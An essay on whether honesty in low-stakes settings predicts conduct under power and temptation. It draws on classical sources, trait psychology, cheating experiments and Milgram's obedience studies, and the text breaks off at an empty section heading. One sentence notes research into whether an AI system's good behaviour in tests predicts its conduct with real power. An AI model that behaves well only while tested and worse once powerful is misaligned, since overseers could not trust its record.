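# Whether human conduct under low stakes predicts conduct under power and temptation

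## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Suppose a town needs someone to take charge of its budget and police force. One candidate has kept the accounts of a local chess club for twelve years. She has filed every receipt, and once, when the cash box was four dollars short, she made up the difference herself and told the members. People who know her think she is the sort of person the town should want. Voters and employers reason this way about most of the people they elect or promote, predicting how someone will behave when a great deal is at stake from how they behaved when little was. Philosophers, historians and psychologists have long disagreed about how reliable such predictions are.

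The twelve years at the club are a *low-stakes observation*. There was never much in the box, and the members could see what she did and throw her out. The town is offering her *power*, which here means control over things other people need or fear, when those people can do little to resist or punish whoever holds it. It is also offering *temptation*, a chance to gain by wrongdoing with little risk of getting caught. The two often occur together, but not always. A night cashier in an unwatched shop has temptation but little power, while a prison guard who works under cameras has considerable power over the prisoners and less temptation.

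### An old doubt

The Greeks had a proverb for the problem. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, credits it to Bias, one of the legendary Seven Sages. The quotation site WIST collects ten English versions, which waver between "rule", "authority" and "office" for the Greek *archē*; the translator Peters, in 1893, chose "Office will show the man". Aristotle's reason for approving of the saying is narrower than the saying itself. Many people, he writes, can exercise virtue in their own affairs but not towards their neighbours, and a ruler necessarily deals with others. He does not mention bribes here, or the intoxication of command. His point is that a blameless private life leaves the relevant part of virtue unexercised. (The chess club treasurer is a little better placed than that, since the money was other people's.)

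In Sophocles' *Antigone*, Creon, who has just become king of Thebes, gives a version of the proverb: nobody can fully know a man's character, will or judgment until rule and law-giving have tested him. O'Sullivan (1990), in *Sophoclean Logic (Antigone 175–81)*, notes that Sophocles elsewhere attributed the saying to the lawgiver Solon, and that Greek poetry had a familiar broader theme that we cannot know anyone's quality until it is too late. Creon's own rule then tests him. He forbids the burial of his nephew, and his son warns him that a man who thinks he alone is wise turns out to be empty when someone opens him up, in the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts. In a speech also on Perseus, the orator Demosthenes later had Creon's lines read out against his enemy Aeschines, a former actor who had often spoken them on stage. Demosthenes alleged that Aeschines forgot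 them as soon as he became an ambassador.

All this is poor comfort to the town, because a test that consists of handing over the office gives its result after the appointment.

Plato's *Republic* sharpens the doubt. In it, Glaucon tells of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. Once he is sure it works, Gyges gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would end up doing the same things, which would prove that people are just only when they cannot safely be unjust.

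He also makes an argument about evidence, and this argument matters more for the town. The perfectly unjust man will have the best reputation for justice, since getting caught is a mark of incompetence. And as long as a just man is honoured and rewarded for his justice, nobody can know whether he loves the justice or the rewards. To find out, one would have to take away his good name and see whether he still acted justly. The treasurer's honesty has earned her a good reputation, which may now get her the job, so her record is consistent with either motive.

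### What differs between the club and the city

At least four things change when she moves. The potential gain is larger. The chance of punishment falls, because club members read the accounts every year, whereas the police who would investigate a theft from the city now answer to her. She gets control over other people, who will start to flatter or fear her. She may also come under pressure from above that a chess club treasurer doesn't face, for example from a mayor who wants a contract to go to a friend.

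Any one of these might alter conduct without the others, so they should be kept apart. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments isolated the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) recounts that an experimenter pressed participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 65 per cent continued to the maximum. When two authority figures gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later. So evidence that people stay honest when more money is at stake would not show that they stay honest when a superior tells them to cheat.

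### Three ways the forecast can fail

In his *Life of Sulla*, Plutarch asks whether high office changes a man's nature or reveals a baseness that was already there. The Roman general Sulla was merry from his youth and wept easily out of pity, and he used his first successes with moderation. But after his victory in the civil war, he addressed the senate while his men slaughtered six thousand captives within earshot, and he told the senators to ignore the noise. Plutarch found Sulla's rival Marius easier to explain, because Marius had been harsh from the outset and power only made him harsher, so his early conduct was a good guide to his later conduct. Plutarch does not answer the question about Sulla, leaving it to "some other treatise".

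His second option runs together two different things, so there are really three ways for a good record to mislead.

One explanation is *concealment*, meaning that the person behaved well because others were watching. Tacitus ends his account of the emperor Tiberius by saying that he had a blameless reputation as a private citizen and as an official under Augustus. According to Tacitus, Tiberius then pretended to be virtuous while certain relatives were alive, and showed his true character only when he no longer felt any shame or fear.

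Another explanation is *change*, meaning that the early conduct was sincere and power then made the person worse. Three chapters before the verdict just described, Tacitus has the senator Arruntius say that absolute power had "ruined and transformed" Tiberius, despite all his experience. Tacitus thus gives both explanations for the same emperor.

The last is an *untriggered disposition*. Suppose the treasurer has always been someone who would take a million dollars but never fifty. She is not hiding this, because she has had no occasion to discover it about herself. The city job will give her the first such occasion, without changing her. Aristotle's remark about people who are virtuous only in their own affairs fits this case better than it fits concealment.

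The candidate's record at the club is spotless in all three cases, so the town cannot use it to tell them apart, but the remedies differ. Watching her when she thinks she is alone might expose concealment. A realistic trial with larger sums might bring out an untriggered disposition. Neither helps with change, because there is nothing to find before the appointment, so the town has to rely on auditors and on its ability to dismiss her.

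### What a correlation means for the town

Stories about emperors cannot show how often any of this happens, so researchers measure the conduct of many people on two occasions and compute a *correlation coefficient*, written r, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1, higher scores on the first measure go with higher scores on the second, and the first score predicts the second exactly. At 0, the first score does not help predict the second. Below 0, high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other. When the first measure is of earlier conduct and is used to forecast the later conduct recorded by the second, r is called the *predictive validity* of the first.

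The number becomes easier to grasp as a bet about pairs. Take a large group of people, score each for honesty in small matters and again for honesty in large ones, and pick two of them at random. How often is the one who behaved better in small matters also the better one in large matters? If r is 0 the answer is half the time. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, tabulates the rest: 56 per cent for r = 0.2 and 67 per cent for r = 0.5. For comparison, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at about 0.4, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63 per cent of the time. The formula, which Li and Tze (2021), in *Analytic and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Common-Language Effect Size Estimate*, take from earlier work by Dunlap, is

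probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.5 the arcsine is π/6, and the result is exactly two thirds.

If small-scale honesty correlated with large-scale honesty at 0.2, a town that always chose the better-behaved of two random club treasurers would get the more honest official 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if it tossed a coin. The town would do better if the candidates differed more in small-scale honesty. Under the same assumptions, if one candidate were just inside the best-behaved sixth of the group and the other just inside the worst-behaved sixth, it would get the more honest official about 61 times in 100 at a correlation of 0.2, and about 79 times at 0.5.

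Those assumptions are that both sets of scores follow a bell curve and that the relation between them is a straight line. Data on grave misconduct probably violate them. If most officials never embezzle anything, most of their scores are zero, and the percentages then show only roughly how strong a given r is.

Whether 0.2 is a small effect is disputed. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, report that the average effect in large surveys of social and personality psychology is about 0.19 to 0.21, which is probably an overestimate because journals tend to publish striking results. For comparison, the effect of drugs such as ibuprofen on pain is about 0.14, and the correlation between the height and weight of American adults is 0.44. They call 0.2 a medium effect, of some use even in the short run, and stress that weak effects add up over many occasions.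 That seems right, but six extra good choices in every hundred would help a civil service that fills thousands of posts more than it would help the town, which is filling one.

Twelve clean years at one club are good evidence of *temporal stability*, the degree to which a person behaves the same way when the same type of situation recurs. The town needs evidence of *cross-situational consistency*, the degree to which people keep their rank order on a kind of conduct from one type of situation to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with temperance. Someone may be moderate at restaurants year after year without being moderate with drink or when she eats alone at home. More years at the club would strengthen the evidence of stability but add very little evidence of consistency.

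### Base rates, and rank against level

A correlation also doesn't show how common the misconduct is. The *base rate* is the share of a group that would engage in it. In Milgram's set-up, 65 per cent of participants continued to the final shock, so the best guess about a participant you knew nothing about was that he would too.

A clean record is weak evidence of honesty when almost everyone has one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 1,000 people might get the city job and that 100 of them would steal from it. Because the club's cash box is hardly worth robbing, nearly everyone leaves the club post with clean accounts, including 90 of the 100 future thieves and 880 of the 900 honest people (the other 20 were careless). Of the 970 people with clean records, 90 are future thieves, so a clean record should lower the town's estimate of the risk only from 10 per cent to a little over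 9. A bad record would be more informative, since a third of the people who have one are future thieves.

Predicting who will behave worse than whom is different from predicting how badly anyone will behave. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, gives an everyday example. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at the motor vehicle office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue as well. The *level* of talking changes with the setting, while people's *rank* stays the same. Correlations capture only rank. If each of ten candidates would steal from the city exactly ten times what he or she took from the club, the correlation between the two thefts is a perfect 1, even though the losses are ten times as large.

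Level can change a great deal between situations. In a 1969 experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent went to help, compared with 7 per cent of those who sat beside a stranger who did nothing. The two groups were different people, so the comparison can't show whether rank held. But even if rank held perfectly, and the 7 per cent were the most helpful people in their group, nine out of ten of those who would help when alone would not have helped beside the stranger. Glaucon's claim about the ring is more extreme. He holds that the level of wrongdoing rises until everyone reaches the same point, which leaves no differences between people for an earlier record to predict.

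The town has to decide which candidate to choose, which is a question about rank, and whether any of them should hold the budget without an auditor, which is a question about level. Even an excellent method of ranking candidates would not settle the second question.

### Four views

The oldest and most popular view is that people have *traits*, lasting tendencies to behave in certain ways, that are strong enough for conduct on small occasions to predict conduct on large ones. *Situationism* is the view that differences between situations explain conduct better than broad traits do, so a person's record in one setting mostly reflects that setting. A third view, familiar from Lord Acton, is that power corrupts, meaning that holding it makes people worse. The biographer Robert Caro has championed a fourth view, that power reveals what was already in the person, whether they had been hiding it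 or had never had occasion to act on it.

The first two are less opposed than they look. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* argues that the situationists are right about what a person does at a given moment and the trait psychologists are right about how a person typically acts over long stretches of time. This doesn't solve the town's problem, because a city treasurer can do most of the possible damage in a single afternoon. Researchers now likewise ask whether an AI system's good behaviour in ordinary tests is evidence of what it would do with real power.

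## The view that character carries over from small occasions to large ones

Trait psychologists do not claim that one honest act is a good guide to the next. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, William Fleeson accepts that researchers found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4 between people's behaviour in one situation and their behaviour in another. Seymour Epstein gave the standard trait reply to such figures in a 1979 paper subtitled "On predicting most of the people much of the time". What someone does on one occasion depends partly on accidents, such as a bad night's sleep or a friend who happens to be watching. Over many occasions these accidents mostly cancel out, and the average shows how the person tends to act. Funder and Ozer use similar reasoning when they defend weak correlations on the grounds that small effects add up over many occasions.

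### How averaging works

Psychologists call this averaging *aggregation*. To calculate its effect, suppose that any two honest or dishonest acts by the same people, such as returning excess change on Monday and reporting working hours truthfully on Friday, correlate at 0.2. Each act is scored on a scale with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores spread), and each person's scores for ten acts are added up. The ten variances contribute 10 to the variance of the total. Each of the ten acts also correlates at 0.2 with the nine others, which adds 90 times 0.2, or 18, so the total has a variance of 28.

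The total for a second batch of ten acts by the same people also has a variance of 28. Each act in one batch has a covariance of 0.2 with each act in the other. There are 100 such pairs, so the covariance of the two totals is 20, and their correlation is 20/28, or about 0.71. Averaging the acts instead of adding them gives the same correlation.

So acts that barely predict one another add up to averages that predict one another rather well. Forecasting a single new act from the first ten is harder. There are only ten pairings, which share 2, and the correlation is 2 divided by the square root of 28, or about 0.38. For k observed acts and a correlation r between any two acts, the general formulas are:

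correlation between two averages of k acts = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

correlation between an average of k acts and one new act = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies them to r = 0.2. The last column converts the correlation with one new act into how often, in a pair of people, the one with the better record also behaves better on the new occasion.

| Acts observed | Correlation with an average of equally many new acts | Correlation with one new act | Bet won |
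|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 64% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 | 65% |

If single acts correlate at 0.2, the correlation between the town's observations and one new act cannot exceed about 0.45, the square root of 0.2, however many acts the town observes. Even if the town knew exactly how someone tends to act, it could not know the chance circumstances of a future occasion, which account for four fifths of the variance in single acts.

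How much the cap matters depends on what the town fears. A long record could forecast well whether a treasurer will pad her expenses every month, because that conduct is itself an average over many occasions. But a hundred observations are hardly better than ten for predicting a single act, such as signing away the pension fund or sending the police to stop a recount.

### A wide spread around a steady centre

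Fleeson's own research shows both halves of this in daily life. His participants carried handheld devices for a few weeks and, several times a day, rated what they were doing at that moment from 1 to 7 on five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. A person's ratings for each trait form what he calls a *density distribution*, which shows how often that person acts at each level.

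A typical person's behaviour varied from occasion to occasion about as much as their emotions did, and more than people's averages differed from one another. *How Stable, Really?* quotes a later conclusion by Fleeson and a colleague, Gallagher, that "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". For example, someone we would call an extravert spends a good part of the week acting like an introvert.

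But each person's average hardly changed. Fleeson found that people's averages for one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages for another. Other researchers have found much the same. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, weekly averages of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated at between 0.93 and 0.96. Averages can be this steady even when behaviour varies widely from moment to moment. By the arithmetic above, if single moments correlated at only 0.2, averages of 36 of them, or about five a day for a week, would correlate at 0.9.

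The correlation between behaviour at two single moments may be higher than 0.2. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, lasting differences between people accounted for 48 to 58 per cent of the variance in momentary behaviour, depending on the trait. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.48 to 0.58 between two moments picked at random, which would raise the cap on forecasting a single moment from 0.45 to about 0.7. Applying these figures to honesty is risky, because people who habitually pick high numbers look consistent in studies where they rate themselves, and outgoing behaviour may be steadier than honest behaviour.

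A correlation of 0.9 between weeks is also better evidence that people are stable over time than that they are consistent across situations. Most people have the same job, family and friends in the second week as in the first, and presumably nobody gained much power in between, so both averages cover the same mix of situations. Xi (2023), in *Consistent Across Situations?*, found that some people are more consistent than others. A person's degree of consistency was similar from one situation to another for extraversion and neuroticism, but not for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Those last two traits are closer to what the town cares about, so a candidate who has been steady in one setting may be less steady in the next.

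### Honesty as a trait

Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton's six-trait model of personality, HEXACO, adds *Honesty-Humility*, which is not among Fleeson's five traits. Their definition, quoted in *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating*, includes "cooperating with others even when one might exploit them without suffering retaliation". This comes close to describing someone who can safely hold power. The trait's four facets are sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed.

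Related research starts from unpleasant traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism and looks for what they share. Its proponents call this common core the *Dark Factor* and describe it as a readiness to pursue one's own advantage at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The Dark Factor overlaps with Honesty-Humility, but the two have different origins. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Honesty-Humility* explains that Honesty-Humility came from the adjectives people use to describe one another, such as "loyal" and "humble" as against "deceitful" and "pretentious", and that its definition summarises those words.

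To find out whether such scores predict conduct, researchers need a situation in which people can lie safely. They usually ask participants to toss a coin or roll a die in private and report whether it gave the winning result. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, pooled the raw data of 16 studies of this kind, with 5,002 responses in all. In most of them a "yes" earned five euros. The experimenters could not tell whether any particular winner had lied, but they knew the chance of winning honestly, and from that they could estimate how many people were prepared to lie:

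share who say yes = d + (1 − d)p

Here p is the chance of an honest win and d is the share of people who would say yes whatever happened. In one of the studies, p was 1/4 and half the participants said yes, so d was one third. Across all 16 studies, d was about 26 per cent.

Honesty-Humility predicted who was prepared to lie. The estimated chance was 38 per cent for someone at the edge of the lowest sixth on the trait and 15 per cent for someone at the edge of the highest sixth. It was 54 per cent among roughly the bottom 2 per cent and 8.5 per cent among roughly the top 2 per cent. The other traits that Heck and colleagues tested did not usefully improve the prediction.

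The questionnaire overlaps with the task, since one item is about whether the respondent would steal a million dollars if certain of never being caught, much like Glaucon's story of the ring. But this overlap doesn't seem to explain the whole link, because each of the four facets predicted cheating, including modesty. In half of the studies, at least two weeks passed between questionnaire and task and the link was no weaker, so participants were probably not just trying to match their earlier answers.

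The scores are better for ranking people than for picking out liars. For 92 per cent of the participants, the estimated probability of lying was below one half. A town that rejected everyone with a low score would turn away many people who would have reported the die correctly.

*Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2024) extended the work to traits that earlier studies had neglected, with 1,916 people and two cheating tasks about five weeks apart. The dark traits predicted lying, almost entirely through the Dark Factor they share. Self-control did not predict lying, which suggests that people who lie in these tasks are not giving in to an impulse they would rather resist.

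Some experiments have found no link. In *How often do you cheat?*, honest and dishonest participants had similar Honesty-Humility scores. The same was true in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, where 75 per cent of participants cheated, a rate the researchers attributed to the situation they had created. Single experiments are weaker evidence than 16 pooled ones, but the high rate of cheating suggests a limit on the whole approach, because a trait distinguishes less between people when the situation pushes most of them to act the same way.

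### The same people, tempted three times

Tempting the same people repeatedly tests directly whether character carries over, whereas predicting a lie from a questionnaire gives only indirect evidence. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) tempted a demographically varied sample of 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart. They used a coin toss, a lottery and a "mind game", in which participants wrote down a number from one to eight, saw a random number on a screen and reported whether the two matched, according to VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again*. The researchers varied the size of the reward and whether a lie earned money or got the participant out of tedious work.

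Nobody knows which individuals lied, so the researchers could not correlate individual records and developed a new statistical model instead. As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of people lie in each of two tasks, and that an honest player wins each task one time in eight. If the same people lie both times, about 31 per cent of all participants will claim two wins. If a new random 30 per cent lie each time, only about 15 per cent will. The researchers can therefore use the number of people who claim two wins to estimate how much the two groups of liars overlap, without identifying anyone who lied.

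Thielmann and colleagues found that honesty was strongly consistent in most cases. People with high Honesty-Humility and low Dark Factor scores lied less. This is probably the best evidence that honesty is a trait, and it answers a doubt dating from Hartshorne and May's 1928 study of schoolchildren.

This research answers the doubt about consistency only for what the researchers call structurally comparable situations. In each task, a participant acting alone could profit from a lie that nobody could prove. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Thielmann says that earlier research found less consistency because it compared very different situations, and she warns that one must always be careful about generalising from one situation to another. Predicting how someone will handle a city budget from how they behave in a chess club requires that kind of generalisation.

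### Honesty by area of life

*The Adaptive Liar* (Garcia-Rada, Mann and colleagues, 2018), a survey of everyday dishonesty, gives some idea of how much less consistent people are when the situations differ more. The researchers asked 1,079 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States to rate how likely they were to do various dishonest things in up to eight areas of life, including work, government, friendship, religion and romantic relationships. The acts included inventing qualifications for a CV, parking in a no-parking zone and lying to a partner about being attracted to someone else. The researchers wanted to know whether an office worker who lies about her hours is more likely to misuse company resources than to lie to her husband.

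The researchers found that a person is probably more honest in some areas than in others. Their statistical model fitted the answers much better when it allowed for this variation, both for students and for the general public.

The study's reliability figures give a rough idea of how large the differences between areas are, which that result does not show. For the 49 acts that everyone rated, Garcia-Rada and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. The formula for this statistic is nearly the same as the one for the correlation between two averages, so it can be used to estimate the correlation between single acts. This gives an average correlation of about 0.27 between two acts from the same area and about 0.20 between two acts from different areas, so most of the consistency remains when the area changes. Garcia-Rada and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out a common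 moral factor.

The answers only show what people say they would do, and someone who gives low ratings to everything will look equally honest in every situation. If the figures are roughly right, the town should prefer candidates with a record of handling other people's money, but a record from another part of life is almost as useful.

### What the view predicts about power

The definition of Honesty-Humility implies that people who score high on it should treat others much the same after gaining power, because they cooperate even when nobody can retaliate. Low scorers should behave worse, since they hold back partly because others can retaliate, and power removes that reason. The rank order of people's conduct should therefore stay the same, but the gap between the best and the worst should widen. On this view, an official who behaves badly in office usually had the same disposition earlier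 but hid it or had no occasion to act on it, and real change in character is rare.

Heck and colleagues tested an idea similar to the widening gap on a small scale. They expected Honesty-Humility to matter more in tasks where an honest win was likely, because a false claim looks less suspicious there. They found clear evidence against this. But nobody could prove a lie in any of the tasks, so the risk of lying varied little between them.

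Nearly all the evidence for the trait view comes from low stakes, and this is its weak point. A private die roll is in one respect a better test than the treasurer's twelve years at the club, because it offers a temptation that an audited cash box does not. But the prize is usually about the price of a sandwich, and the participant has no power over anyone. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, found that larger rewards did not increase lying in the standard task, apparently because people worried about being exposed as liars. When they redesigned the task to remove that worry, people lied more as the reward grew. Dishonesty can therefore rise with the stakes, and it is an open question whether people who lie less than others at low stakes still do so at high stakes.

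The cap of 0.45 holds only if an act in high office correlates with small acts as strongly as small acts correlate with one another. If small acts correlate at 0.2 among themselves but at only 0.1 with acts in high office, the cap falls to 0.1/√0.2, or about 0.22, even with an unlimited number of small acts to forecast from. The town would then pick the better of two candidates about 57 times in 100 at best, however many years at the chess club it had to judge from.

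## The view that the situation decides

A situationist would say that the treasurer's twelve clean years mostly reflect the job of keeping a chess club's books, and that in another post she would behave much as other people do in it. William James had noticed something of the kind by 1890. In a passage that *Personality Theory* reprints, he describes the youth who is "demure enough" in front of parents and teachers but "swears and swaggers like a pirate" among his friends. James relied on everyday observation, but in the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, two researchers at Teachers College in New York, set out to measure how conduct changes with the situation.

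### Ten thousand schoolchildren

Hartshorne and May's Character Education Inquiry, which John D. Rockefeller paid for, appeared in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. For the volume on deceit, they tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each, in places ranging from private schools to an orphanage. Fairchild (2006) describes the inquiry in a history of moral education in American schools.

The researchers needed situations in which a child would wrongly think that nobody could find out what they had done. To test for cheating, they gave pupils a vocabulary test, collected the papers and copied the answers. At a later lesson, they returned the unmarked originals with an answer key and left the pupils to mark their own work. Any improvement over the copied answers was cheating. In another test, pupils had to complete a puzzle with their eyes shut, and the chance of succeeding three times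 in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096.

To test stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, supposedly part of a puzzle that nobody asked them to solve. The pupils then returned the boxes, which were numbered to match the seating plan, to a large container at the front of the room. The tests of lying included asking the pupils whether they had cheated. The full set of tests had 22 chances to cheat in class, four in athletics, two at party games and one at homework.

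Hartshorne and May found that only 6 per cent of schoolchildren never cheated, according to Dawson's *The Child Who Cheats* (1985). A child's score on one kind of test was a poor guide to the same child's score on another, and later writers usually put the average correlation between tests at a little over 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. Under their "doctrine of specificity", what a child does depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations and on whether the child understands what the act implies.

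This conclusion is stronger than the figures support. If any two tests correlate at 0.2 because the same disposition is at work in both, that disposition accounts for a fifth of the variance in each test, which is not negligible. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found a modest common factor of this kind, which left much of the variance unexplained. Some of the Inquiry's own results are also hard to reconcile with strict specificity. Fairchild lists among them the findings that deception ran in families and that more intelligent children were more honest. Situations alone cannot explain why some children cheat more than others on the same test.

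The table in the previous section also uses a correlation of 0.2. With that correlation, someone who pooled enough of these tests could predict a child's average honesty fairly well, but not whether the child would take the dime.

### Mischel's ceiling

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel extended the doubt from honesty to personality in general. He reviewed research on many traits and found that correlations between conduct in one situation and conduct in another rarely rose above about 0.3, as did correlations between personality questionnaires and conduct. In "Character and Consistency", a chapter of *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris restates Mischel's argument that the idea of broad traits was "untenable" because it presupposes that people behave with substantial consistency, which researchers had looked for and not found.

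With a correlation of 0.3, the better-behaved of two people in one setting is also the better-behaved in another about 60 per cent of the time. Behaviour in one setting predicts 9 per cent of the variance in the other (0.3 squared). The remaining 91 per cent includes the effect of the situation, but also measurement error, chance and the ways in which individuals react differently to the same circumstances. Mischel himself complained in a 1973 paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that readers had wrongly taken him to mean that people show no consistencies and that situations are the main cause of behaviour.

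To find out how much situations do, someone has to vary them deliberately and watch what happens.

### What Milgram varied

Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments with about 1,000 people from the New Haven area between 1960 and 1963. Doris examines them in detail in another chapter, *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*. A participant arrives for what he believes is a study of memory, and a rigged draw makes him the "teacher". The experimenter, in a lab coat, straps the "learner" into a chair in another room. The learner, an affable accountant, is in on the deception. For each wrong answer, the teacher is told to give him a shock 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The shocks are fake, but the teacher has received a real one as a sample.

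At 150 volts the learner shouts that his heart is bothering him and demands to be let out. At 270 he screams, and after 330 he makes no sound. If the teacher hesitates, the experimenter gives four scripted prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ends the session if the teacher still refuses.

In this version, 26 of the 40 participants (the 65 per cent given earlier) continued to the highest shock. W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook account, reports that a group of psychiatrists had predicted fewer than 1 per cent would do so. Many of those who obeyed sweated, trembled and groaned. Doris takes their distress as the best evidence that they believed the shocks were real. Two other researchers removed doubt about this by having participants give real shocks to a puppy, and 77 per cent obeyed to the end.

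Milgram then changed one feature at a time.

| What the participant faced | Share who gave the maximum shock |
|---|---|
| Free choice of shock level, no orders to raise it | 3% |
| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | 21% |
| Participant had to press the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 30% |
| Standard version | 65% |
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant ran the memory test | 93% |

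Doris points out that differences in character can't plausibly explain the gap between the top and bottom rows, since Milgram would have had to recruit, by chance, 39 decent people for one version and 37 vicious ones for the other. Some changes to the experiment had less effect than one might expect. Women obeyed exactly as often as men, and when Milgram moved from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, obedience fell to about 48 per cent, a drop Doris describes as not significant.

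Other researchers found similar rates of obedience elsewhere, with 63 per cent among adults in Jordan and 85 per cent in Germany. In a Dutch version, participants were told to unsettle a job applicant with increasingly disparaging remarks during a test that would decide whether he got the job, and 22 of 24 made every remark.

Ethical rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment, so in 2009 Jerry Burger published a partial one that stopped everyone at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. This was a sensible place to stop because 26 of the 33 participants who went past it in Milgram's standard version went on to the end. In Burger's replication 70 per cent were ready to go past it, compared with 82.5 per cent (33 of 40) in Milgram's version.

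### Situations on the same scale as traits

These results look far more impressive than a correlation of 0.3, but percentages and correlations are different units. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments, including Milgram's, into correlations and got values of around 0.4. With two groups of equal size, the conversion is:

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

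Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who obeyed in each group, and p is their average. The share who obeyed was 0.65 with the experimenter in the room and 0.21 with the experimenter on the telephone, so p is 0.43 and r is 0.44. If a correlation of 0.3 is too small for traits to be taken seriously, a correlation of 0.44 is not overwhelming evidence for the influence of situations. Doris replies that no situationist he knows of ever claimed that situations determine conduct almost completely.

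However, the comparison depends on which situations one chooses. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, r is 0.90. Funder and Ozer's point holds for moderate changes in a situation, but a move from a chess club to control of a city's budget and police may not be moderate.

Hartshorne and May's figures measure whether people keep the same rank across situations, while Milgram's measure how many people obeyed in each version. Each of Milgram's participants took part only once, so the experiments cannot show whether the people who obeyed orders given by telephone would also have been the most likely to obey in person. Funder, in *Contrary to Belief, Not Everyone Will Blindly Follow Orders*, objects to the common reading that almost anybody would obey. In the standard version a third did not, although everyone heard the same protests from the learner.

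### Who obeyed

It is unclear what distinguished the third of participants who defied the experimenter. Alan Elms and Milgram gave personality tests to some of the obedient and some of the defiant participants. The obedient participants tended to score higher on a scale of authoritarianism, which partly measures deference to superiors. But Elms and Milgram found no single personality pattern in either group, and Milgram later called the link with authoritarianism suggestive but "not very strong". He also found that education and occupation had weak effects. He was still certain that obedience had a complex basis in personality, but he doubted that psychologists knew how to measure it.

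In 2015, Laurent Bègue and colleagues published a follow-up study of people who had taken part in a French version of Milgram's obedience experiment, staged as a television game show. The more conscientious and agreeable participants had been willing to give stronger shocks.

That is one small study, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, it is worse for the town than a correlation of zero, because the conscientiousness and agreeableness that make someone an excellent club treasurer would also make them more likely to go along with a superior who wants something terrible. A town worried about a corrupt mayor would then be choosing the wrong candidate. Some philosophers have similarly suggested that Milgram's participants had compassion, but that another virtue, obedience, outweighed it.

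### The argument against character

Doris and Gilbert Harman turned findings like these into an argument about virtue. It runs as follows.

1. A virtue, as philosophers in Aristotle's tradition understand it, is a *global trait*. An honest or compassionate person acts accordingly across many different situations, including ones that make it difficult.
2. If most people had such virtues, careful observation would show most people behaving well across such situations.
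3. Careful observation does not show this.
4. So most people do not have the virtues.

The first premise, as Doris states it, requires only that someone with a trait act on it with a probability "markedly above chance". He adds that the useful evidence comes from situations he calls *diagnostic*, which are so unfavourable to good conduct that something in the person is needed to explain it. A chess club's annual audit is far from diagnostic, because good conduct is easy there.

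Harman and Doris support the third premise mainly with studies of compassion, and they are struck by how trivial the decisive circumstances were. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin had a woman drop a folder of papers in front of people leaving a telephone booth. Of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 stopped to help, but only one of the 25 others did. The following year John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. Among those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late.

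Some of this evidence has not held up well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes replication problems with the dime study, though many other studies have found that mood affects helping. It also describes research by Philpot and colleagues, who watched 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of the recordings. But the average scene had about 16 bystanders and fewer than four of them intervened, so any given bystander usually did nothing.

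Doris concedes that a study which observes each person once gives no direct evidence about anyone's consistency. He argues instead that if situations strongly affect behaviour, and people meet many kinds of situation, they must behave inconsistently. He could have made a stronger argument from the seminarian study. If the hurried and unhurried seminarians were otherwise alike, at least 53 per cent of them must have been people who would help when unhurried but not when hurried, because a smaller share could not produce the difference between the two groups' rates of helping.

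Harman and Doris's argument works well against the belief that most people can be relied on to act well in any situation. It is much weaker against the belief that some people are reliably better than others, because being in a hurry could have made every seminarian less helpful without changing how they ranked against each other. The argument clearly implies that nobody should run the town's budget without an auditor, but Hartshorne and May's weak correlations are better evidence on which candidate to pick.

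### Local traits and what they mean for vetting

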